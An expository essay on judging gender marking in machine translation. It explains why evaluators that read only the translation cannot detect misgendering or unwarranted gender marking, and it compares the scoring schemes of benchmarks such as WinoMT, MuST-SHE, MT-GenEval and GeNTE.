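# Judging gender in machine translation with and without the source sentence

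## What makes the gender marking in a translation correct?

Machine translation systems translate a sentence, called the source, into another language. Developers compare these systems on thousands of sentences, and because human assessment is slow and expensive, other programs do much of the scoring, including checking gender. English speakers can talk about a teacher, a citizen or themselves without indicating anyone's gender. This is harder in Spanish, Italian, German or Greek, where many words have masculine and feminine forms. A system translating from English into one of these languages may therefore add a gender that the English didn't state, drop one that it did, or change one to the other. Nobody can tell which of these happened without the source sentence, but some automatic evaluators use only the translation.

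### Gender in grammar and gender in people

Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, class English as a natural gender language. Most English nouns for people (teacher, child, politician) can refer to anybody, and a person's gender shows mainly in the pronouns "he" and "she". In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish, French and German, every noun has a gender, including nouns for things, and articles, adjectives and pronouns change form to agree with it. In Italian, some verb forms also change. Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues (2023), in *From Inclusive Language to Gender-Neutral Machine Translation*, give the example of "Everybody is gone", which becomes *tutti sono andati* in the masculine and *tutte sono andate* in the feminine. Gender can be marked even in a sentence without a noun. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) point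 out in *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, that "happy" in "I am happy" becomes *contento* for a man and *contenta* for a woman.

A noun's grammatical gender differs from a person's gender. Spanish *mesa* (table) is feminine and *despacho* (desk) is masculine, but this tells us nothing about the objects themselves. For nouns that refer to people, the two usually match, but *persona* and *víctima* are feminine whoever they refer to, and the words around them agree with the noun. *El género en español* (2016), a guide to Spanish usage, requires the feminine participle *trasladada* ("taken") even when the victim is a young man. German *das Mädchen* ("the girl") is neuter, and a later pronoun may agree with the noun (*es*) or with the girl's gender (*sie*).

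An evaluator that only counted feminine endings would misjudge all of these cases. A form should count only if it indicates a person's gender. Rescigno and colleagues therefore ignore nouns for things and don't assign a gender tag to Italian adjectives such as *sensibili*, which has the same form for everyone.

### One English sentence, four Spanish ones

Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "Working as a teacher makes me happy". It contains no gender cue, meaning a word that states a person's gender, such as "she", "Mr" or "sister". A source without such a cue is an ambiguous source; one that has it is a cued source. They give four Spanish versions:

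- *Trabajar como profesor me hace contento* (masculine)
- *Trabajar como profesora me hace contenta* (feminine)
- *Trabajar como docente me hace feliz* (neutral)
- *Trabajar como persona que enseña me procura mucha alegría* (neutral, roughly "working as someone who teaches gives me a lot of joy")

The masculine and feminine versions mark the speaker's gender on both the noun and the adjective. The version with *docente* and *feliz* replaces both with words that have the same form for either gender. The last version restructures the sentence, and although *persona*, *mucha* and *alegría* are grammatically feminine, they don't indicate the speaker's gender.

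### Adequacy and fluency

Translation researchers have long distinguished fluency, which is how grammatical and natural a translation is in its own language, from adequacy, which is how faithfully it preserves the meaning of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, stress that the two call for different evidence. A Spanish reader who has never seen the English can largely judge the fluency of *Trabajar como profesora me hace contenta*, but not its adequacy, because adequacy is a relation between two texts. The feminine would be right, for example, if the English were "Working as a schoolmistress makes me happy".

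Some gender errors are also fluency errors. One Italian translation that Rescigno and colleagues discuss describes the same "you" as both *asciutta* ("dry", feminine) and *bravo* ("good", masculine) in one sentence. A reader can see the clash without the English, but needs the English to know that the original "you" had no gender.

That last point depends on counting what the source leaves open as part of its meaning. Gain and colleagues do so, defining an adequate translation as one that preserves what the source leaves open as well as what it states. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", "his" may refer to either man, so a translator who settles on Mohan without support from the context has added information. Gender works the same way, except that the grammar of the target language may force a choice. Their rule is to keep the ambiguity where a natural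 equivalent exists, and to accept several versions as equally compatible with the source where none does. Spanish forces no choice for the teacher, since *docente* and *feliz* are ordinary words. In other sentences neutrality takes a long paraphrase, and translators must judge how much awkwardness it justifies.

### A table of verdicts

When a sentence mentions one person, the source and the translation can each express masculine gender, feminine gender or neither, which gives nine combinations.

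| Source states | Target is masculine | Target is feminine | Target is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine ("he", "Mr") | Correct | Misgendering | Disputed: the cue is missing, but no false gender appears |
| Feminine ("she", "sister") | Misgendering | Correct | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Nothing | Unwarranted gender marking; disputed if the form is a masculine generic | Unwarranted gender marking | Correct |

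A translation misgenders someone when its wording contradicts a gender cue in the source. Gender marking is unwarranted when the translation uses masculine or feminine wording for someone whose gender is ambiguous in the source. A masculine generic is a masculine form that speakers use for people of mixed or unknown gender. A sentence that mentions several people needs a separate verdict for each.

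Every column contains more than one verdict, so the column alone does not determine the verdict. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues reduce the nine cells to three labels. "Correctly gendered" covers the two matching cells. "Wrongly gendered" combines two different mistakes: misgendering, which contradicts a stated fact, and unwarranted marking, which guesses at an unstated one. "Neutral" covers the whole right-hand column, whether or not neutrality was called for.

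They leave that verdict out because, they argue, a neutral translation of a cued source may be unnecessary but only avoids marking gender, and so is not wrong by definition. They make an exception for sentences in which gender is the point, such as a statement that men have more heart attacks. These made up less than 3% of their test data, and they left them for later work. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023), an earlier paper on neutral translation into Italian, sets a stricter standard, under which the system should not neutralise a person's gender when it is known and relevant.

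How much a neutral version loses varies from sentence to sentence. One English speaker thanks "Mrs Oostlander" for her work as a delegate. The neutral Spanish version calls her *su Señoría Oostlander*, a member of the delegation, and the reader still knows who did what. More is lost in a sentence from *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* about a politician who "has a sister who is a Commissioner". Three professional translators were asked to neutralise the Italian, and two produced nothing. The third wrote that the politician was closely related to a member of the Commission, which would be equally true of a brother or a daughter, so the reader no longer knows that the two are siblings.

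Whether gender marking is correct also depends on the person it refers to. In its guidelines on gender-neutral language, the European Parliament (2018) recommends gender-specific terms for individual persons, particularly in grammatical gender languages, and asks writers to respect how people wish to be addressed. It also expects translators to preserve gender-specific language that an author chose deliberately. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020), add that avoiding gender through passive or reflexive grammar can invalidate someone's identity. So a single verdict for this cell, whether lenient or strict, will be wrong for some sentences.

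### Does a masculine generic state a gender?

The other disputed cell depends on what a masculine form means. Spanish translators have traditionally used the masculine *los ciudadanos* for "the citizens" when the population includes women and men. Mendívil Giró (2020) defends this practice in *El masculino inclusivo en español*. He argues that masculine is the default gender, that masculine nouns for people, with some exceptions, carry no information about sex, and that avoiding the masculine is unnecessary. If he is right, *los ciudadanos* adds no information about sex to the English and should count as a correct translation.

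Experiments suggest, however, that readers tend to take the masculine generic as referring to men. Gygax and colleagues describe French studies in which people had trouble accepting that someone's sister could belong to a group of *musiciens* ("musicians", masculine), even after explicit instructions to take the word generically. The review *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* reports the same male bias in story writing, estimates of the share of women in a role, and reaction times. Rescigno and colleagues therefore instruct annotators to tag an overextended masculine as masculine, even when its use is generic. The European Parliament discourages the masculine generic but tolerates it as an exception for the names of functions, such as *député* in a French rule on what each member may do.

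The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mendívil Giró describes what the form encodes in the grammar, and an experiment on what readers picture does not refute that. For a translation, though, what readers understand seems at least as important. The defence also fits only groups and unspecified individuals. The teacher in the example is one particular speaker, and *profesor* with *contento* reads as a sentence by a man, so someone who readily accepts *los ciudadanos* can still object to that version.

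### The norm of gender-neutral translation, and the dispute over it

The bottom row of the table depends on a norm as well as on grammar. Advocates of gender-neutral translation hold that a translation should avoid marking a person's gender when the source does not state it. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues name three harms they want to prevent: repeated stereotypes, unfair representation of gender groups and unequal quality of service. As examples of the behaviour behind these harms, Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues note that systems tend to translate "the student" as masculine *lo studente*, and "the doctors and the nurses" as male doctors and female nurses. Service is unequal if, for instance, first-person sentences come out masculine by default, because women then have to correct translations that men can mostly use as they are.

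Readers may accept neutral wording more readily than expected. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* includes an online survey in which 98 people compared neutral and gendered Italian translations of English sentences. They preferred the neutral translation in 42.5% of responses, found the two equivalent in 36.5% and preferred the gendered one in 21%. The paper suggests that sympathy for inclusive language, more than linguistic judgement, may explain the result. Respondents were still less keen on neutral translations that lost more of the source's meaning or changed its tone.

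Instead of using neutral wording when the source is ambiguous, a system can produce every grammatically correct gendered alternative and let the user choose, as in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024). In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a scoring method that treats masculine, feminine and neutral translations of an ambiguous source as equally valid and counts any unexplained difference between their scores as bias. Under that rule, every entry in the bottom row of the table would be "correct". They depart from the rule in one of their own tests, which favours evaluators that score neutral versions above gendered ones.

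Inclusive language can also take forms other than neutral wording. Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues compared 30 institutional guidelines, half for English and half for Italian. Most of the English guidelines cover genders beyond women and men, but most of the Italian ones do not. The Italian guidelines often recommend naming both women and men, as in *i professori e le professoresse*, which makes women visible but leaves out non-binary people. Some speakers have invented new endings for Italian, such as *-u*, which the Accademia della Crusca, a prominent Italian language academy, opposes. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), who work on neutral translation, present it in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* as a complement to such forms, not as a prescription.

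Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues concede that not all speakers perceive neutral language as inclusive, citing *Neutral is not fair enough* (Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet, 2023). In that study, French students read a sentence about someone described without gender marking, such as *l'élève* ("the pupil"), and then decided whether a second sentence, beginning with *il* ("he") or *elle* ("she"), continued it sensibly. In the first experiment, they took 1,468 milliseconds on average after *il* and 1,594 after *elle*, and made more errors with *elle*. In the second, the double form *un·e élève*, which shows both genders, nearly eliminated the time difference (1,446 against 1,467 milliseconds).

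So a male bias can survive neutral wording. This finding is narrower than the citation suggests, because the experiments measured reading times, not whether anyone felt included. They also had no condition with a plain masculine generic, so they cannot show that neutral wording is no better. Earlier results conflict, and Spinelli and colleagues list several studies in which neutral forms removed most or all of the bias. Their own participants were 108 women and 9 men, all psychology students.

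### Classifiers, judges, references and gold labels

Applying the table automatically requires a program that reads text and something to check its output against. The program can be a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into fixed categories, here "gendered" and "neutral". It can also be an LLM judge, a large language model that receives the task as a written prompt and so needs no training data for it. The evaluation is target-only if the program receives only the translation, and source-aware if it also receives the source.

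A reference is a human translation used as a standard of comparison. It records one translator's choice, so if that translator wrote *profesor*, the neutral *docente* will look like a deviation. A gold label is a human annotation that a test's designers treat as the right answer. Here, it records which gender, if any, the source calls for. Every source sentence in the GeNTE and mGeNTE test sets has one. Suppose a classifier reads *Trabajar como profesora me hace contenta* and returns "gendered". If the gold label records that the English states no gender, the two together show that the marking is unwarranted, but only because a person has already read the English.

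## What can be judged from the translation alone, and what cannot?

The Spanish sentence *La doctora perdió su teléfono* is about a female doctor who lost a phone. Because *su* can mean "her", "his" or "their", a system could produce this sentence from any of three English sources:

- "The doctor lost her phone."
- "The doctor lost his phone."
- "The doctor lost their phone."

Suppose the possessive refers to the doctor each time. The Spanish is then correct for "her", misgenders the doctor for "his", and is arguably unwarranted in using the feminine for "their", where the English has no gender cue. A program that reads only the Spanish receives the same input in all three cases, so it has to return the same verdict each time and will be wrong at least twice. Better software or more training data cannot help, because the Spanish does not contain the information that distinguishes the cases.

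The third verdict includes "arguably" because Spanish has no everyday neutral noun for one doctor. *Doctor* and *médico* both have feminine forms, and *profesional* keeps one form but needs *el* or *la* before it. Gain and colleagues would accept either gender where the target language requires a choice. Rescigno and colleagues use "error" only for a swap between masculine and feminine. When a translation adds gender to an ambiguous source, they call it "bias" and say the sentence can still be acceptable.

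The argument holds even under the permissive rule of Jang and colleagues, which accepts any gender when the source is ambiguous. Under that rule, a feminine translation is correct if the source has "her" or "their" but wrong if it has "his". A target-only evaluator sees the same translation in each case and gives the same verdict, so it must misjudge at least one.

Real systems produce such cases. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, gave ChatGPT two English sentences in which a cook makes soup for a housekeeper because "he" or "she" helped clean the room. The sentences differed only in the pronoun, and both times ChatGPT used the feminine *la governante* for the housekeeper. In the "he" version it left out the Italian pronoun, as Italian grammar allows, and the verb form *aveva aiutato* ("had helped") is the same for men and women.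 Nothing in the Italian conflicts with *la governante*, so a reader without the English has no reason to suspect a mistake.

An evaluator can still often be right by guessing. If nine in ten Spanish sentences with *la doctora* came from English sentences with "her", a program that always answered "correct" would be 90% accurate on them but miss every error.

Translation systems can be right by accident in the same way. A system that ignored pronouns and always wrote *la governante* would be correct whenever the English had "she". Manna and colleagues therefore score pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. Their metric, Minimal Pair Accuracy, is the share of pairs in which both translations have the right gender. They built the pairs from WinoMT, a test set of English sentences about people in various occupations, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating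 Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. In an earlier paper, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) found that the general-purpose language model Llama 2 chose the right gender in 48.9% of its Italian translations but passed only 13.1% of the pairs.

### Two systems with the same score

Developers usually want to compare whole systems, but uncertainty about single sentences doesn't average out over many of them. For example, two systems might translate 100 English sources, of which 50 are ambiguous and 50 contain a cue, as follows.

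| | 50 ambiguous sources | 50 cued sources | Neutral outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | All neutral | All gendered, matching the cue | 50% |
| System B | All gendered | All neutral | 50% |

A target-only evaluator that counts neutral outputs gives the same score to system A, which follows the norm of gender-neutral translation in every sentence, and system B, which never follows it.

Even under the lenient scheme of Piergentili and colleagues, which doesn't count the neutral half of B's translations as wrong, B has 50 wrongly gendered translations and A has none.

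Anyone can build both systems from mGeNTE, the test set of Savoldi and colleagues. For each target language, it has 750 ambiguous and 750 cued English sentences, each with a gendered and a neutral human translation. System A uses the translation that suits each source and system B always uses the other one, so both have 750 neutral sentences out of 1,500.

### How much the counts narrow down

The counts still have some value. Let p be the share of sources that are ambiguous, q the share of outputs that are gendered, and u the share of all sentences that have both properties and so have unwarranted gender marking. A target-only evaluator can measure q, but the developer wants to know u.

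Sentences with unwarranted marking all have an ambiguous source and a gendered output, so u cannot be larger than p or larger than q. For the lower limit, note that p + q counts the sentences with both properties twice. The share with at least one of the properties is therefore p + q − u. That share cannot exceed 1, so u must be at least p + q − 1, and of course it cannot be negative. Together:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ u ≤ min(p, q)

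With p = q = 0.5, as in the example, the share of unwarranted marking can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. System A has the lowest value and system B the highest, so p and q alone cannot give tighter limits. If 80% of the outputs were gendered, the range would be 0.3 to 0.5. Only 50 sources contain a cue, so cues can justify at most 50 of the 80 gendered outputs, and at least 30 must be unwarranted.

The distance between the two limits equals the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, so it is largest when p and q are both one half. An even split like mGeNTE's is useful for testing whether a system can distinguish the two kinds of source, but a count of gendered outputs alone can be least informative on such a split.

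Rankings are also unreliable. Suppose one system produces 40% gendered outputs and another 60% on the same evenly split sources. Unwarranted marking is between 0 and 40% for the first system and between 10% and 50% for the second. These ranges overlap, so the system with more gendered output may have less unwarranted marking.

### When the sources are constant or known

If every source is ambiguous, p = 1. The lower limit becomes 1 + q − 1 = q, and the upper limit is also q. The share of unwarranted marking then equals the share of gendered outputs, so the evaluator needs only the translations.

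One of the data sets that Piergentili and colleagues use contains 1,080 Italian translations by GPT-4, all from ambiguous English sentences. Human experts judged 740 neutral and the other 340 at least partly gendered. Because none of the sources contains a gender cue, the rate of unwarranted marking is 31.5%, if masculine generics count as gendered. If a tenth of the sources had contained a cue, the rate could have been anywhere from 21.5% to 31.5% with the same 340 gendered outputs. If half had contained one, it could have been anywhere from 0 to 31.5%.

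If all the source sentences are alike in whether they specify gender, the count is exact, but the test covers less. A system that neutralised everything, even "Mrs" and "sister", would get a perfect score on ambiguous sources. Savoldi and colleagues raise this problem about the study that produced the GPT-4 translations, which left open whether the model could tell when neutral wording was appropriate.

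When the sources are mixed, an evaluator can get the same certainty if someone has labelled each source sentence, because it can then group the translations by source condition and count within each group. Benchmarks do this with gold labels.

Some tasks need no source information because the rule doesn't depend on a source. For example, an office may want all its Italian documents in gender-neutral wording and ask a program to rewrite them. Piergentili and colleagues note that their target-only prompts can be used unchanged to evaluate neutral rewriting within one language.

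However, knowing that a source is cued is not always enough to judge its translation. Suppose all 100 sources are "The doctor lost her phone" and a system translates each as *El doctor perdió su teléfono*. A classifier with two labels, "gendered" and "neutral", labels all 100 translations "gendered". Because a cued source should get a gendered translation, the system scores 100% while misgendering the doctor every time. The evaluator has to report whether each form is masculine or feminine, and somebody has to know which gender the cue indicates.

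Even then, the evaluator must check each translation against its own source, because totals can't show whether the translations are correct. Suppose half of the cued sources have "he" and half "she", and half of the translations are masculine and half feminine. The translations could all be right, but a system that swapped the two genders throughout would produce the same totals and get every translation wrong.

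Rescigno and colleagues use two measures, precision and recall, and both require the source sentences. Precision is the number of correct gendered outputs divided by the number of gender tags in the translations. Recall divides the number of correct outputs by the number of gender tags in the sources. A reader who has only the translations can count the tags in them, but not the correct outputs or the tags in the sources.

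### What the translation does reveal

A careful reader, or an accurate program, can learn several things from the target text alone:

- whether it expresses anyone's gender, once the reader has set aside words such as *persona* whose gender is only grammatical;
- how many of the gendered forms are masculine and how many feminine;
- how fluent it is;
- whether it contradicts itself about someone's gender, for instance by taking up a masculine noun with *ella* ("she").

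Fluency is the easiest of these to overrate. Gain and colleagues point out that a perfectly fluent translation may omit content, change a name or reverse who did what to whom, and that readers can miss such errors in the fluent output of recent systems until they compare it with the source. A wrong gender in otherwise good Spanish is the same kind of error.

The balance of masculine and feminine forms is informative when the sources are held constant. In their earlier paper, Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" in the WinoMT sentences with "they", producing sources such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". No source then had a gender cue, so they treated the balance as a measure of each model's default gender and called it Prior Bias. Of the gendered Italian forms their software detected, 85.3% were masculine for Llama 2 and 75.2% for TowerInstruct,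 which builds on Llama 2 with extra training for translation.

These percentages leave out every output in which the software found no gender. They show which gender a model uses more often when it marks one, but not how often it leaves gender unmarked.

The same figures would be hard to interpret without the sources. Output with 85% masculine forms might reflect a strong default, or it might be a faithful translation of the minutes of a men's club. A strong default on ambiguous sentences also does not imply frequent misgendering on cued ones. In the later study by Manna and colleagues, TowerPlus had the strongest masculine default of the three translation models they tested, between 89.1% and 92.8% depending on the language. It also had the highest Minimal Pair Accuracy, from 64.3% in Italian to 87.0% in Spanish, so it was the best of the three at departing from masculine forms when it had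 a cue.

### Contradictions inside the translation

In the Spanish sentence *El doctor perdió su teléfono y ella tuvo que comprar otro* ("The doctor lost the phone and she had to buy another"), *el doctor* is masculine and *ella* is feminine. If they refer to the same person, the translation is probably wrong, and a reader can tell this without the English.

The reader cannot tell from the Spanish alone which word to correct. If the English was "The doctor lost her phone and she had to buy another", the mistake is *el doctor*. With "his" and "he", the mistake is *ella*. With "their" and "they", the source supports neither form, and changing one to match the other would make the Spanish consistent but still assign a gender the source doesn't specify. An automatic correction that made the pronoun agree with the noun would hide the error whenever the noun was the mistake.

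The contradiction may not be an error, because *ella* may refer to someone else, such as a colleague from the previous sentence who had to replace the doctor's phone. Some apparent contradictions are normal grammar, as when a text calls a man *la víctima* and later *él*. So an evaluator has to work out who each word refers to before counting a contradiction, and may need to read more than one sentence to do so.

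Contradictions between grammatically linked words can also be too rare to be a good test. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) reports a manual check of 100 segments from each of three systems that translated English speech into Italian and French. Nouns always agreed in gender with their articles and adjectives, whether that gender was right or wrong. Clashes appeared only between words with no grammatical link, such as the feminine *chercheuse* ("researcher") and the masculine *professeur* ("teacher") for the same person. These are the cases where a reader most needs to check that both words refer to the same person.

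A later study by Manna and colleagues allows a rough comparison between consistency and correctness. To validate another part of their method, they measured how often the article and the noun agreed in gender in translations by three models. The table shows those figures alongside the same models' Minimal Pair Accuracy.

| Model | Target language | Article and noun agree | Minimal Pair Accuracy |
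|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | Italian | 97.4% | 33.3% |
| GemmaX2 | Italian | 99.3% | 43.2% |
| TowerPlus | Italian | 98.2% | 64.3% |
| TowerInstruct | Spanish | 99.5% | 43.6% |
| GemmaX2 | Spanish | 100.0% | 72.2% |
| TowerPlus | Spanish | 99.4% | 87.0% |

In Italian, TowerPlus passed nearly twice as many pairs as TowerInstruct, but its agreement rate was less than one point higher. GemmaX2 had the best agreement in both languages but the best accuracy in neither. The two columns are not strictly comparable. The agreement figures cover only the 64% to 70% of outputs in which the software could identify both words, and a pair can fail either because the gender was wrong or because the software detected none. The agreement figures also measure only whether an article matches its noun, not whether a later pronoun does. Still, a program that looked only for mismatched articles would have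 found almost nothing wrong with any of these models, including one that failed two thirds of its Italian pairs.

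## How do benchmarks supply what the source would have told the evaluator?

The accuracy scores in that table come from a program that identifies the gender of one noun in the translation and compares it with a gold label. People had already read the English and recorded whom "he" or "she" refers to, so the program doesn't have to. Many benchmarks for gender in translation work this way. They differ in how they store the label and in how they score a translation whose gender the program cannot identify, and the scoring choice alone can change a score by more than ten points.

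### WinoMT, step by step

Stanovsky and colleagues assembled WinoMT from two older test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, which test whether programs can tell whom a pronoun refers to. It has 3,888 English sentences. The gold labels give the gender of one person per sentence: 1,826 are male, 1,822 female and 240 neutral. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", the label records that the doctor is female. Scoring then takes four steps:

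1. A translation system translates every sentence. One Spanish version of the example begins *El doctor le pidió a la enfermera*.
2. An alignment program matches English words with Spanish ones and pairs "the doctor" with *el doctor*.
3. A morphological analyser, which identifies the grammatical features of words, reads *el doctor* as masculine.
4. A script compares "masculine" with the label "female" and counts an error.

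The English does play a part in the second step, but only to locate the right noun. No step interprets "her".

To validate the method, two native speakers marked the gender of the noun in each of 100 translations for every combination of system and language. The program's labels matched 87% of their annotations on average, while the annotators agreed with each other on 90%. Some disagreements come from the languages themselves. The French and Italian article *l'* doesn't show gender, and Hebrew spells the words for a male and a female baker the same way.

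This exercise tested how well the program reads the target, not whether the gold labels are right. For the labels, Stanovsky and colleagues rely on the two original test sets, where people agreed on roughly 95% of the pronouns.

Misreadings also narrow the range of scores. Suppose that 13% of readings are wrong, that each wrong reading swaps masculine and feminine, and that correct and incorrect translations are misread equally often. A system that gets 90% of genders right would then score about 80%.

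The original scores, from 2019, are now out of date. Google Translate gave the right gender in 39.6% of Italian translations, 53.1% of Spanish, 59.4% of German and 63.6% of French. The best result was Microsoft Translator's 74.1% in German, and the worst was SYSTRAN's 28.9% in Ukrainian. Stereotypes had a large effect. Google's Spanish translations had the right gender for 67% of stereotypical roles and 46% of the others.

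*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* lists Italian scores between 42.6% and 60.9% for six open models from 2020 to 2024. Manna and colleagues tested three of the models for that paper and took the other three scores from a study they published in 2025. For every model, the overall score equals the number of correct masculine and feminine sentences divided by 3,888, to within rounding. That total includes 240 neutral sentences, but apparently none of them ever counts as correct. If so, a perfect Italian translation system could score at most 93.8%.

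The pipeline also counts a translation as wrong if the software finds no gender in it. This happened with 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations. TowerInstruct scored 58.6%, but would have scored 71.4% if all of those translations were right.

### Correct, wrong or inconclusive

Renduchintala and Williams (2021), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, gave such outputs their own category. They also used sentences whose grammar determines the gold label. In "My nurse is a good father", for example, the nurse must be a man. They generated their sentences with a small English grammar and avoided cases such as "Carlotta's dog accompanies her to kindergarten", where "her" could be Carlotta or another girl.

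As with WinoMT, the program aligns the occupation noun with its translation and reads the gender. The result is correct if the gender matches, wrong if it is the opposite, and inconclusive if the program can't determine the gender. The table shows four of the 20 languages for one translation model, M2M-100. The last column excludes inconclusive cases.

| Target language | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Correct, of those decided |
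|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 73% | 26% | 1% | 74% |
| Spanish | 61% | 21% | 17% | 74% |
| Greek | 59% | 34% | 7% | 63% |
| Italian | 53% | 25% | 22% | 68% |

Spanish is 12 points behind German in the first column but level with it in the last, where Italian also overtakes Greek. Neither column is simply the right one. Renduchintala and Williams trace most inconclusive results to bad translations, so leaving those results out would make a system that often mistranslates the noun look better than it is.

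Here too, "correct" refers only to gender. One of their examples translates "My sister is a carpenter" as *Mi hermana es carpenteria*. The Spanish for a female carpenter is *carpintera*, and *carpenteria* looks like a misspelling of the word for "carpentry", but the translation passes because the word reads as feminine. They state this limit and don't offer the scheme as a replacement for general measures of translation quality.

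### Labels stored in pairs of references

A benchmark can also store the label in two human translations that differ only in gender. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) does this for MuST-SHE, which has about 1,000 segments from TED talks for each of two language pairs, English–Italian and English–French. For "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", spoken by a woman, the correct Italian reference is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* and the deliberately wrong one is *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*. A program counts how many of the gender-marked words in each reference also occur in a system's output.

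One system transcribed the speech and then translated the transcript into Italian. It produced 41.1% of the marked words in the correct form and 17.5% in the wrong form. The remaining words, about 41%, matched neither reference because the system used other words or left something out. The scores therefore describe only the part of the output that matches one of the references.

They are still much more sensitive than a general quality score. The same system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, was 24.1 against the correct references and 22.4 against the wrong ones. Only about 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 words in the references mark gender, so swapping them all hardly affects the score.

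The label can also contain information that the written source lacks. In about half of the segments, speakers talk about themselves and only the voice indicates their gender. For the women among these speakers, the same system produced 15.9% of the marked words in the feminine and 34.5% in the masculine. When the researchers attached the speaker's gender to each transcript, the feminine figure rose to 43.0% and the masculine fell to 10.4%. MuST-SHE's labels count *Sono nata* as correct, but someone who had only the transcript and followed the norm of gender-neutral translation would call it unwarranted gender marking.

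Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022), in *MT-GenEval*, also use paired references, for sentences from Wikipedia in eight target languages. Their rule looks only for evidence of the wrong gender. Let R be the set of words in the correct reference, C the set in the reference with the opposite gender, and H the set in the system's output. The words that occur only in the wrong reference are

U = C \ R

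and the output is incorrect if it contains any of them, that is, if U ∩ H is not empty.

One benchmark sentence is about a librarian who is run over by a car, and the context shows that the librarian is a man. The correct Spanish reference has *el bibliotecario* and *atropellado*, and the incorrect one has *la bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. Both references also contain *la biblioteca*, so if the program ignores capitalization, *la* is not unique to the incorrect reference, and U is {*bibliotecaria*, *atropellada*}.

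Suppose a system writes *La encargada de la biblioteca fue arrollada por un coche* ("The woman in charge of the library was run over by a car"). This has the wrong gender, but it passes because it contains neither word in U. A neutral paraphrase or an empty output would also pass.

The rule can also mark a good translation as incorrect. In an Italian example about a woman who was a chief brigadier, U is {*il*, *brigadiere*}. A translation that correctly calls her *la brigadiera* still counts as incorrect if it uses the masculine article *il* anywhere else, as in *il gruppo* ("the group").

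To measure how often such cases arise, Currey and colleagues asked two professional translators to judge the output of three commercial systems on 600 source segments. Measured against these judgments, the automatic verdicts had an F-score, which combines precision and recall, ranging from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish, with Italian at 0.83. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between systems, but not to trust the verdict on a single sentence.

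These results come from the part of the test set in which an earlier sentence supplies the gender cue. Another part consists of sentence pairs with the gender cues switched, and a system gets credit only if both translations pass. The annotators agreed too rarely on that part for a validation.

The four tests treat a translation without recognisable gender in four ways.

| Test | What holds the label | A translation with no recognisable gender is |
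|---|---|---|
| WinoMT | An annotation on one English noun | Wrong |
| Renduchintala and Williams | The grammar of the English sentence | Inconclusive |
| MuST-SHE | A correct and a wrong reference | Neither correct nor wrong |
| MT-GenEval | A correct and a wrong reference | Correct |

None of these benchmarks distinguishes skilful neutral wording from a failure to translate the noun. This matters less when the source sentence calls for a particular gender, as nearly all of theirs do. But it makes the benchmarks unsuitable for ambiguous sources, where neutral wording may be the aim.

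### GeNTE and mGeNTE

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* introduced GeNTE for Italian, with English source sentences that either leave gender ambiguous or contain a cue to it. Savoldi and colleagues extended it to Spanish, German and Greek as mGeNTE, which has 6,000 entries. Each of the four language pairs has 750 ambiguous and 750 cued sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. All four pairs share 987 of the English sentences.

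For the cued half, the researchers searched Europarl for words such as "Mr", "her" and "sister". For the ambiguous half, they searched for words such as "you", "citizens" and "went", which have no gender in English but often require one in the target language. They then checked each sentence by hand and labelled it neutral, feminine or masculine.

The manual check was necessary because a pronoun doesn't always indicate someone's gender. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* contrasts two sentences with "his". One thanks Commissioner Byrne "for his cooperation" and is labelled masculine. In the other, an accused employer has "to prove his innocence". Here "his" is generic, so the sentence belongs with the ambiguous ones, but a program that searched for gendered pronouns would label it masculine.

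The gendered reference for each sentence normally comes from Europarl, where 97.2% of the collected Italian translations used gendered forms. Professional translators then rewrote the gendered wording to produce the neutral reference. For a source sentence that cues gender by calling a Commissioner "he", the gendered Spanish reference has *el Comisario* and the neutral one has *la representación de la Comisión* ("the Commission's representation").

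Even a gender-neutral reference by a professional translator can change the source's meaning. In one ambiguous source sentence, pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law. The gendered Spanish reference begins *Los pensionistas están a favor*, and the neutral one begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). The neutral version avoids gender as intended, but it makes a weaker claim, so it is not a fully adequate translation.

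There are also many ways to make a sentence gender-neutral. Three translators per language independently neutralised the same 200 sentences, and all three produced identical versions in only 9.3% of cases for German, 11% for Spanish, 13.5% for Italian and 14.9% for Greek. So a good neutral translation may share few of its neutral words with the reference.

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* tests this problem on Italian output from the translation service DeepL, which the researchers had edited to use neutral wording where the source was ambiguous. They classified each sentence by whether its BLEU score was higher against the gendered or the neutral reference. This method was right for 92% of the gendered translations but only 52% of the neutral ones, barely above chance. The GeNTE classifier therefore classifies the translation as "gendered" or "neutral" without using a reference, and a script can compare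 the result with the label.

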